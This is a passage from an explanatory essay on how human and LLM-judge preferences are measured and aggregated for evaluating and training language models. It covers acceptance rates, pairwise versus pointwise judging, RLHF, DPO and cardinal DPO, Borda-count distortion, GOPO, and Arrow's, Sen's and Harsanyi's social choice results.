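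Each response had only one rating, so when a judge and a worker disagree, we can't tell who is right. Claude Opus 4.7 may have noticed faults that workers missed. Random mistakes by workers would lower the ordering scores, but they would tend to cancel out in the average, so they couldn't explain a gap of 3.23 points. Whoever is right, an employer told that 3 per cent of responses are acceptable would make the opposite decision from one told that 61 per cent are.

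### A standard that rises over time

Acceptance also depends on when people judge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors could vote for either response, call a tie or say that both were bad. The study included only votes between models whose versions were fixed, so changes to the models could not explain any change in the votes.

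For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Relative verdicts were steadier. In 2024, visitors who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share of wins had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but few people were voting then, and 92 per cent of the votes came in 2024.

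Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A visitor says that both responses are bad if even the better one falls below her standard. Suppose she values two responses at 60 and 50. With a standard of 55 she votes for the first, and with a standard of 65 she rejects both. She prefers the first response in both cases, so a ranking can't show that her standard has risen. A drop in her approval doesn't establish that the models have become worse, because her standard may have risen instead.

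They also checked other explanations. After they adjusted for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was 1.63 points a month. It was 1.90 among visitors they could follow for at least a month, so it didn't come only from stricter people joining. Visitors who arrived later were also stricter on their first vote. But the data contained no prompt texts, so subtler changes in what people asked may have contributed. The votes also couldn't show whether visitors had raised their standards or become better at noticing mistakes.

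Over the same period the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both responses in 20.6 per cent of all votes in August 2024, compared with 19.4 per cent in May 2023. Measuring progress by the share of acceptable responses would therefore have shown no improvement.

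The drift was similar for most models, so Chen and colleagues could correct for it. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include the model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A site can make this correction only if it keeps some old, unchanged models in its comparisons.

### Good scores and bad choices

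A judge can also give scores that are roughly right and still choose badly between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the true values of two responses to an easy prompt are 90 and 80, and those of two responses to a hard prompt are 30 and 20. A judge scores them 80, 85, 20 and 25. The correlation between the scores and the true values is 0.97, because the judge can tell the easy prompt from the hard one, but the judge prefers the worse response to each prompt.

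Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder form of this with GPT-5 as the judge. It marked four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 once he removed differences between prompts. To measure how useful the judge was for choosing, he calculated

recovery = (value of the judge's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice).

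On average, the judge captured 21 per cent of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for a random choice. Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variation in its marks and 81 per cent of the variation in the reference scores, but these differences don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different marks, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same mark about two thirds of the time. The exact figures depend on the accuracy of the reference scores, which came with the dataset.

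### One response at a time or two together

Landesberg then tested whether the judge chose better when it saw two responses together (pairwise judging) than when it scored each one alone (pointwise judging). On 7,000 pairs, pairwise judging reduced the share of ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Where the pointwise marks had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge chose correctly in 78.5 per cent of cases when it compared the responses directly. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflated the overall recovery, though both methods were tested on the same pairs. The improvement was less reliable when the judge had to find the best of four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

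*MENLO* (2025), by Chenxi Whitehouse and colleagues, tests how well judges can tell whether a response reads as if a native speaker wrote it, in 47 language varieties. Its results also favour pairwise judging, since LLM judges matched human ratings better when they saw two responses together. They still did worse than human annotators.

Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), but with a different test. They added features to responses that LLM judges tend to favour but that don't make a response better, and checked whether the judges' preferences changed. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for preferences based on pointwise scores.

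Coarse marks may explain part of both results. Suppose a judge's impressions of two responses are 6.4 and 6.2. If it rounds to whole marks, both get a 6 and the difference is lost, as in many of Landesberg's ties. If flattery is then added to the second response and raises the judge's impression of it to 6.45, a pairwise judge switches to that response, while both pointwise marks stay at 6. Pairwise judging picks up small differences whether or not they reflect quality. A developer choosing among honest attempts by one model has good reason to prefer it, but it is riskier for a leaderboard whose entrants can tune their responses to please the judge.

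Neither experiment tested whether a response was good enough to use. Lyu and Thompson's results suggest that judging responses together can make this harder to tell. When their fine-tuned Qwen judge was given all the responses to a task at once, with worked examples, it ordered more pairs correctly, but its average marks for whole occupations matched the workers' less well, with the correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.09. The same pattern appeared on a second set of tasks and workers. The judge's marks now mainly reflected how a response ranked against the others, so a poor response could get a high mark if the rest were worse. However, the format, the examples and the questions all changed together, and judges without this fine-tuning showed no consistent loss.

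Chen and colleagues suggest always asking both which response is better and whether the responses are acceptable, because a comparison can't show whether both are bad and separate marks often can't show which is better. Katoch and colleagues combine comparisons and marks in one statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability. In their simulations with 30 AI models, this method needed fewer judgements to recover the true ranking than win rates or average marks did in almost every setting. The method requires choosing how much weight to give each kind of judgement. Katoch and colleagues weighted the two equally in their experiments, but caution that the choice matters.

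## Training a model on comparisons

Preference training uses people's choices between responses to change how a language model answers. It is common where software can't check whether a response is right. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which she prefers, even though neither is correct or incorrect. Asking her to score each poem would yield more information, but *Optimal Social Choice Functions* points out that most people find it much easier to compare options than to state precise utilities.

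### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model that can already answer prompts, collects pairs of responses and asks people, usually called labellers, which response in each pair they prefer. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. The model assigns a reward r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, and these rewards are usually the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

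In the last step, the developer trains the language model to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over all the prompts:

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model returns y to prompt x, πref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the model's average reward on the prompt. The second measures how much the model differs from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

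If we could adjust the model's answers to each prompt separately, the best probabilities would be

π(y|x) = πref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers the painkiller question with A 20 per cent of the time, with the misspelt B 50 per cent and with the dangerous C 30 per cent. If A beats B in 95 per cent of comparisons, and B beats C as often, the rewards for A, B and C are 5.89, 2.94 and 0. With β at 1, the trained model returns A 88.0 per cent of the time, B 11.6 per cent and C 0.4 per cent. With β at 2, the penalty for departing from the starting model is larger, and the trained model still returns C 4.8 per cent of the time.

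### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best probabilities, which we can rearrange to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Any trained model therefore has an implicit reward, which depends on how much training has changed the probability of each response. In the example with β at 1, training made A 4.4 times as likely as before and B 0.23 times as likely. The first number is 19 times the second, which matches A's 19 to 1 odds over B.

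The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The developer can put the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO and RLHF lead to the same result.

### What cancels and what does not

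Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the choices the formula predicts or which model is best. If we add 10 to the rewards for A, B and C, the differences between them stay the same, and the formula uses only those differences. The average reward on that prompt rises by 10 for every possible model, because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

An increasing relabelling keeps the rewards in the same order but can change the best model. Suppose we raise the reward for B from 2.94 to 5.3, which is still below A's 5.89. With β at 1, the best model now returns B 58 per cent of the time and A 42 per cent. The starting model returned B more often than A, and A's smaller lead in reward no longer outweighs the penalty for moving as far from that model.

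If a model could give the best response to every prompt, a ranking of the responses to each prompt would be enough to train it. In practice, a change that improves the answers to some prompts often makes others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The model's average fit to the labellers' choices improved, but its fit on 27 per cent of the prompts was worse at the end than at the start. Averaging over prompts determines which of these trade-offs are worth making, and it requires information about how much better one response is than another, which a ranking does not provide.

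### One serious fix against two small ones

Suppose a developer can release one of two models, which differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, which raises the reward on that prompt by 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, which raises the reward by 0.2 on each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is better overall because 100 is more than 0.4. If we multiply all the rewards for the medical prompt by 0.001, every comparison within a prompt stays the same, but the medical correction now adds only 0.1 and model B is better overall.

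Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always choose the most preferred model from comparisons within prompts, however many it has. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response to each prompt is better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
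3. Both developers give the same answers to every comparison within a prompt, so the training method receives the same data from both.
4. It must therefore choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the model she likes less.

The proof would still work if the two developers also agreed about every gamble between responses to the same prompt. We could then build an interval scale for each prompt, with B 0.9 of the way from C to A, and still not know which model to release. Asking labellers for finer judgements within each prompt wouldn't help, because we would still lack a common unit across prompts.

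The theorem concerns the worst case. If one feasible model is at least as good as the others on every prompt, comparisons within prompts are enough to find it. The proof doesn't establish how often real training forces a choice like the one between the medical fix and the spelling fix, or how much a developer loses by choosing badly.

### Comparing whole models

A second theorem in the same work explains when an average reward is the right thing to maximise. Suppose a developer has preferences over whole models, including models that choose their answers at random, and these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility. Whitfill and Slocum show that there is then a reward r(x, y) such that she prefers one model to another exactly when its total,

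Σ Σ π(y|x) r(x, y),

is higher, where the sums run over all prompts and responses. They get this from an older theorem about choice under uncertainty, by treating prompts as possible states of the world, responses as outcomes, and a model as a plan that fixes the chance of each outcome in each state. The total has no separate weights for the prompts, so the reward must already reflect how often users send a prompt and how much a good answer to it matters.

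The rewards are fixed except that we can multiply them all by the same positive factor and add a constant that can differ between prompts. These constants cancel in training. Comparisons within prompts determine much less, because they would still hold if we multiplied the rewards for each prompt by a different positive factor.

But the developer's preferences over models are themselves only a ranking, so she never has to say how much she prefers one model to another. If we ask her to choose between the model with the medical fix and the model with two better-written answers, her choice settles that trade-off directly. We can also use a standard gamble to find the relative value of two fixes. Suppose she is indifferent between a model that always has one of the spelling fixes and a model that has the medical fix 0.2 per cent of the time. Then the medical fix must be worth 500 times as much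 as the spelling fix, because 0.2 per cent is 1 in 500.

So the title *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* is slightly misleading. Ordinal answers can be enough if people compare the right things, but in ordinary preference data they only compare two responses to the same prompt. Comparing the strength of preferences would also work. A labeller might say she prefers A to C on the painkiller prompt more strongly than she prefers one goldfish poem to another, which links the two prompts without any numbers.

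In practice, a whole model is hard to judge. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide whether she prefers GPT-4o or Grok 3. Judging responses to a small bundle of prompts is much easier, but they cover only a tiny part of what a model does.

Preferences between whole models may also violate the axioms. Independence implies that the value of a response to one prompt doesn't depend on the responses to others. Suppose a hospital's staff ask the same question in English and in French, and either of two treatment plans might be fine as long as everybody gets the same one. A sum of separate rewards for each response can't represent that preference.

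### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose keeping the comparisons within prompts and also asking how much money the improvement is worth. A labeller puts the better response on top and enters the most she would be happy to spend to get it in place of the worse one. If the amount were any higher, she would rather keep the money. Training then makes the difference between the two rewards match the amount, w, by minimising

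(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)².

The same change works for DPO, with the implicit rewards in place of r. They call that version cardinal DPO, or CDPO.

They collected over 25,000 judgements on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The five labellers were undergraduates and freelancers paid about $15 an hour. They reported that entering an amount added about 6 to 10 per cent to the time per pair. One of the highest values, 6.34 after rescaling, was for a full explanation of data structures over a response that contained only a spreadsheet error. A low value, 0.13, was for the more formal of two accurate explanations of "nuclear family".

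To check the method against preferences over models, labellers compared pairs of models. The models in each pair differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could compare them as wholes. In 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, CDPO chose a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other. DPO did so in 83.29 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that labellers preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of these, preferred DPO's in 4, and were indifferent in the other 12.

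This experiment is the most direct evidence for the method because it tests the preferences that the theorem is about. It also shows that plain choices usually led to the right model, at least with three prompts. The method's advantage may be overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that gave promising results.

In a simulation, an existing reward model took the place of the labeller. Training on the exact difference in reward gave a final average reward 50 per cent higher than training only on which response was better, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after more than 14,000. The simulated differences contained no errors, so this result is close to the best that such data could produce.

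They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the amounts from people.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an LLM | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
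| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on style, as intended. But both models favoured the preferred response only about half the time, and both lost more than 90% of their Arena-Hard battles. The benchmark results come without margins of error. The size of CDPO's advantage also depended heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. On the measure weighted by willingness to pay, CDPO led by 28.4 percentage points with β at 0.01 and by 5.4 with β at 0.25. It was ahead on that measure each time, so the results are better evidence that CDPO has an advantage than of how large the advantage is.

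### What the payments assume

The labellers didn't spend any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found little difference between real and hypothetical payments. If labellers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, it wouldn't change which model is best, but it could if they exaggerated some kinds of improvement more than others. A labeller who knows that safety is supposed to be important can enter $100 for a corrected dose and 20 cents for a corrected spelling at no cost to herself. She also isn't the person who would take the painkiller, and it is unclear how she should price a stranger's safety.

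The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that $5 represents five times as much value as $1. This is reasonable for small sums, but avoiding a serious medical error may be worth a large one. Suppose someone has $1,000 to spend, and her utility for money is the logarithm of what she has left. She would pay up to $632 for one improvement and up to $1 for another. The first is worth 1,000 times as much utility to her as the second, but the payment is only 632 times as large. Nobody can pay more than they have, so willingness to pay tends to understate the value of the most important improvements.

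I would worry most about the rescaling.

Some labellers' amounts of money vary more widely than others', so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with their uniqueness theorem, but that theorem only allows all the rewards in one person's preferences to be multiplied by the same factor. Each pair in the training data came from a single labeller, so dividing by five labellers' different standard deviations rescales the rewards for different prompts by different factors.

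Suppose one labeller sees only medical prompts and enters $20, $60 and $100, while another sees only poems and enters 20 cents, 60 cents and $1. After the division, their amounts are identical, and the payments no longer provide the common unit they were meant to. The problem is much smaller if each labeller gets a large random mix of prompts, because differences in spread then come mostly from the labellers. Treating those differences as mere habit is still an assumption about how to compare people. Some labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement fixed at 1 instead of amounts of money. On a small shared set, the labellers' agreement was about 67 per cent.

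### The Borda count

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a related result by treating prompts as voters. They assume that a trained model has a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and that further training only changes which strategy it applies to which prompts. The model can't always distinguish similar prompts, so it must sometimes use the same strategy for prompts that need different ones.

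The first example uses the Borda count, a voting rule. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, her second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0, so an option gets one point for each option it beats. If a reward model can't distinguish the prompts, and labellers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the strategies by their total wins, which gives the same order as the Borda count. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, also connects the Borda count with DPO.

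The example has three prompts and three strategies. The numbers below are one choice that fits it.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

A model that can't tell the prompts apart has to use one strategy for all of them. C has the highest total utility, but A wins the Borda count because C is a close second on every prompt and Borda points don't reflect how close. If C's utilities were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the rankings would be the same and A would be the best strategy. A model that could recognise the third prompt would use B there and A elsewhere, and the rankings would be enough to find that solution.

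The economist Eric Maskin sees the Borda count more favourably. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, he argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it stops a voting rule from responding to the intensity of people's preferences. The Borda count can respond to intensity, since ranking many options between two others is some sign of a large gap in utility. But the number of options in between also depends on which options are available. If we add two slightly worse copies of C, ranked just below it on every prompt, A gets 8 points and C gets 9, so C now wins even though the utilities of A, B and C haven't changed.

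### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the average utility of the best model that training could have produced divided by that of the model it does produce. They prove that for any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least a constant times the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided that there are far more prompts than both strategies and distinctions the model can draw between prompts.

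The argument is easiest to follow for a model that can't tell any prompts apart. Suppose it has 100 strategies, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy. However the training method combines the rankings, the model must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10 per cent of the time. Say this is strategy 7. We can now choose utilities that fit the rankings but make that a bad decision:

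- For prompts in group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing.
- For all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that match the rankings.

A model that always used strategy 7 would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives about 51.

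These utilities were chosen to make the training method fail, so the theorem doesn't predict a loss of this size in practice. Zhao and colleagues think the problem does affect reasoning. A model that backtracks, stopping to question its own steps, wastes words on easy problems but avoids errors on hard ones, much as strategy C does fairly well everywhere. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro as an LLM judge to compare correct answers with and without backtracking. Under standard instructions, it chose the answer without backtracking 78 per cent of the time on one set of mathematics problems, and the answer with backtracking 22 per cent of the time. On a second benchmark the gap was smaller, at 52 to 41 per cent.

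The judge's preference is reasonable, since both answers were correct and the one without backtracking was usually shorter. But the test left out cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and there a judge would presumably favour it. We therefore can't tell whether the judge would prefer answers without backtracking overall. The experiment also didn't train a model on the judge's choices.

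Adding a little numerical information to the comparisons can greatly reduce the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the distortion below a fixed limit by also asking for some utilities. The number of these questions grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling labellers to record a tie unless one response is significantly better, which works if success is close to all-or-nothing. Utilities, like willingness to pay, help only if a given number means the same thing on every prompt.

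### When noisy choices supply the unit

Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem for labellers whose choices vary. It assumes that, on each prompt, strategy i beats strategy j with probability

ui/(ui + uj),

where the utilities ui and uj lie between 0 and 1. Even if the training method knows these probabilities exactly, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies, and no longer just to its square root. The bound is higher because the second theorem lets some prompts have much larger utilities than others, whereas the first holds even when every prompt's utilities add up to 1.

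Many noisy choices by one person can reveal her utilities, but the formula depends only on the ratio of two utilities, so comparisons within a prompt reveal only that ratio. Suppose two responses to a medical prompt have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and two poems written for another prompt have utilities of 0.009 and 0.001. The better response wins 90 per cent of the time on both prompts, but the improvement is worth 0.8 on the medical prompt and 0.008 on the poetry prompt. Collecting more votes between responses to the same prompt would not reveal that difference.

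Most work on RLHF assumes instead that the probability is

e^ui/(e^ui + e^uj).

The win rate now depends on the size of the difference between the utilities. A win rate of 90 per cent means a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, on every prompt, so the noise provides a common unit across prompts. If this assumption is correct, enough choices by one person reveal all the information about their preferences that is required for training.

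Both formulas fit any set of votes equally well, because the first becomes the second if we replace each utility with its logarithm. So we can't tell from the votes which one describes the utilities we should average. Debreu's conditions don't settle this either when people compare responses only within prompts. They can give each prompt its own interval scale, but we must still assume that equally reliable choices on two prompts reflect equally large differences in utility. That assumption is open to the objection that readers choose a clean answer over a misspelt one as reliably as they choose a safe dose over a dangerous one.

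Another problem is that real datasets typically contain a single choice for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note. The reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how reliable that choice would be. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that when no scores fit the true choice probabilities, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores that come closest, so getting a score for every response is no evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is right.

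Worst-case results also depend on the assumptions made about noise. In the classical theory, where voters rank options without mistakes, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit, while counting first choices does as well as any rule that doesn't use chance. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, find this odd, since counting first choices ignores most of each ranking. They resolve the tension by assuming that voters' rankings vary randomly, following an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies distortion to training on the choices of users whose utilities differ.

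### Training on ranks alone

Some later work has moved towards richer feedback, which *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, describes as a fragmented field. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, went the other way and discarded the sizes of the rewards. They started from a common training method called GRPO, which has the model write several responses to a prompt and converts each reward r into

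(r − mean of the rewards for that prompt) / (their standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive values more likely and responses with negative values less likely. GOPO bases these values only on how the responses to a prompt rank. The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. If the model writes four responses to a medical prompt and four to a request for a poem, each set gets the values 2, 2/3, −2/3 and −2.

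| Place | Reward, medical prompt | Reward, poem | GRPO value, both prompts | GOPO value, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Second | 9 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Third | 1 | 0.01 | −0.88 | −0.67 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | −2 |

The medical rewards are 100 times as far apart, but GRPO gives both prompts the same values. This removes any common unit the reward model might have had. GOPO also removes the relative sizes of the gaps within each prompt. Both methods still make trade-offs between prompts, using a convention that gives every prompt about the same influence regardless of the stakes.

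Choi, Saha and colleagues tested GOPO on tasks such as summarising and chatting, with three sizes of the language model Qwen3. GOPO reached higher average rewards than GRPO, and an LLM judge preferred its responses at most stages of training. With the largest model, GOPO matched GRPO's final reward on held-out summarising prompts by step 100, when the judge preferred its responses to those of the fully trained GRPO model 52 per cent of the time. Part of GOPO's speed may come from larger updates. The experiments used eight responses per prompt, which makes the average squared value 1.7 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO.

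The result is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's. A reward model trained on plain choices estimates only roughly how much better one response is than another, so discarding its estimates may remove more error than information. Willingness to pay adds information that the choices don't contain. But a judge's win rate counts every prompt equally, as GOPO does, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles the prompts that matter most.

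## Adding up preferences over people

Suppose a developer has to choose one default model for three users, and a procedure such as the standard gamble has given each user an interval scale. (The numbers are imaginary.)

| | Model X | Model Y | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.6 | 0.5 | X by 0.1 |
| Second user | 0.6 | 0.5 | X by 0.1 |
| Third user | 0 | 0.9 | Y by 0.9 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.9 | Y by 0.7 |

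The majority prefers X, but Y has the higher total. An interval scale permits multiplying the third user's numbers by 0.1, which changes them to 0 for X and 0.09 for Y. She still prefers Y and would accept the same gambles, but Y's total falls to 1.09, below X's total.

The total depends on how much one of her units is worth in the other users' units. With the original numbers, Y has the higher total as long as 0.9 of her units are worth more than 0.2 of theirs, so one of her units must be worth more than about 0.22 of theirs.

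One repair is to rescale each person's scores so that their least-liked option gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. With only X and Y, the gap between the two is then 1 for every user, and X wins by 2 to 1. But suppose we add a model Z, which the first two users put at 0 on their original scales and the third puts at 0.5. The first two users' scales now run from Z to X, so Y gets 0.83 from each of them and beats X by 2.67 to 2. The winner has changed even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y, and Z's own total is only 0.56.

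The repair also has a moral problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates with food. One person is happy with a cheap diet and another is satisfied only by caviar. Both score 1 when they get their favourite food, but treating them as equally well off isn't obviously fair.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

We could try to avoid the problem of units by combining people's orders instead of their numbers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can meet five conditions when there are three or more options:

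- The method works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual orders.
- The group's order is also complete and transitive.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, the group's order puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

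Majority voting breaks the second condition, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count breaks the fourth. In the encyclopedia's example, fifteen people rank four options. One ranks them y, x, z, w, six rank them x, z, w, y, and eight rank them z, x, y, w. Option z beats x by 37 Borda points to 36. If the first person changes her ranking to x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 37 to 36, although all fifteen still order x and z as before.

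Maskin would defend this result, because the first person now ranks two options between x and z, which is some sign of a stronger preference. But she may have had the same preferences all along and submitted the second ranking to get x instead of z. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that people can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences under any method that picks a single winner from rankings, unless the method has a dictator or only two possible winners.

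Arrow's theorem assumes that we have only each person's order of preference. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that giving each person an interval scale doesn't remove the difficulty if the scales are unconnected. Independence lets us compare X and Y using only each person's numbers for those two options. On an interval scale, we can rescale any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, 0.6 and 0.5 can become 1 and 0, or 100 and 3. We can therefore learn only which option the person prefers from the two numbers, so we still have only orders to combine.

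Comparisons between people do remove the difficulty, and several kinds are enough to satisfy versions of all five conditions.

| What we can compare between people | A rule that this permits | Result for the three users |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Choose the highest total | Y, by 1.9 to 1.2 |
| Levels | Choose the option whose worst-off user is best off | Y, by 0.5 to 0 |
| A shared zero | Choose the option that leaves the fewest users below zero | Y, if zero means "just good enough to use" and everyone places it at 0.3 |

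The rule in the last row resembles an acceptance rate. If "acceptable" means the same to every rater, a developer can count acceptances without knowing how the raters' units compare. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, cautions that even if we can compare both levels and differences, the available rules cannot address a range of questions about distribution.

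### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding utilities in 1955. He imagined an impartial planner who ranks gambles on behalf of a group, and made three assumptions. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the planner's preferences satisfy them too, and the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody in the group is. He proved that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For our three users, apart from an arbitrary constant,

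W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃.

Under the third assumption, two gambles that give every user the same utility must have the same W, so W depends only on the users' utilities. If a gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes, each user's utility for it is the average of her utilities for the outcomes, and the planner's utility, W, must likewise be the average of its values for the two outcomes. Averaging the users' utilities therefore always averages W, which means W is a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

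The usual objection is that the theorem gives no way to measure the weights. A planner with weights of 1, 1 and 1 chooses Y, and one with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 chooses X, and both satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Requiring equal weights doesn't solve this, because multiplying the third user's numbers by 0.1 and her weight by 10 leaves W the same. A weight of 1 therefore means nothing until we decide how her units compare with the others'. Luce and Raiffa's objection also applies here, because utilities from gambles may reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how much they care about the outcomes.

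### Whether the comparison is a fact or a value

Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that no empirical test could establish such comparisons. On this view, anyone who adds up different people's utilities is making a value judgement about how much each person's preferences count and presenting it as a measurement. The example of the three users supports this argument, since the third user's choices fit her scale equally well before and after we multiply it by 0.1.

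Harsanyi thought that comparisons of feelings between people were a matter of fact. If two people have similar bodies and histories and behave alike in similar circumstances, he saw no scientific reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels ten times as much as the other. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists lack a developed language for discussing anything richer than choices because the economist Paul Samuelson set a strict standard for which concepts are meaningful. Private feelings are also harder to compare between people than health or resources.

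I think evidence can settle large differences but not small ones. We might learn that the third user is blind and her screen reader can't handle model X's output, while the other two find Y slightly wordy. That is good evidence that her unit is worth more than 0.22 of theirs, which is enough to choose Y. If the threshold had been 0.95, no observation of this kind would have been precise enough. We also need a value judgement that the total is the right thing to maximise.

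Voting can avoid these comparisons by giving everyone equal weight, but not if its purpose is to maximise utility. Majority rule between two options gives the highest total utility if everybody gains equally from getting their way, so a utilitarian defence of equal votes treats people's stakes as equal. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the total is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. The three users' stakes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so weighted voting chooses Y.

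A better defence of equal votes is that they can express people's equal standing, whatever they have at stake. Another is that with two options, nobody can gain by voting against her own preference, whereas a developer who added up reported stakes would encourage everyone to exaggerate. Equal standing is a strong reason in an election, but a weaker one when a company chooses a default setting and one user can't use the option that the majority slightly prefers. AI leaderboards don't give people equal votes anyway, because one visitor can vote many times.

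### Why a pooled fit gives Borda scores

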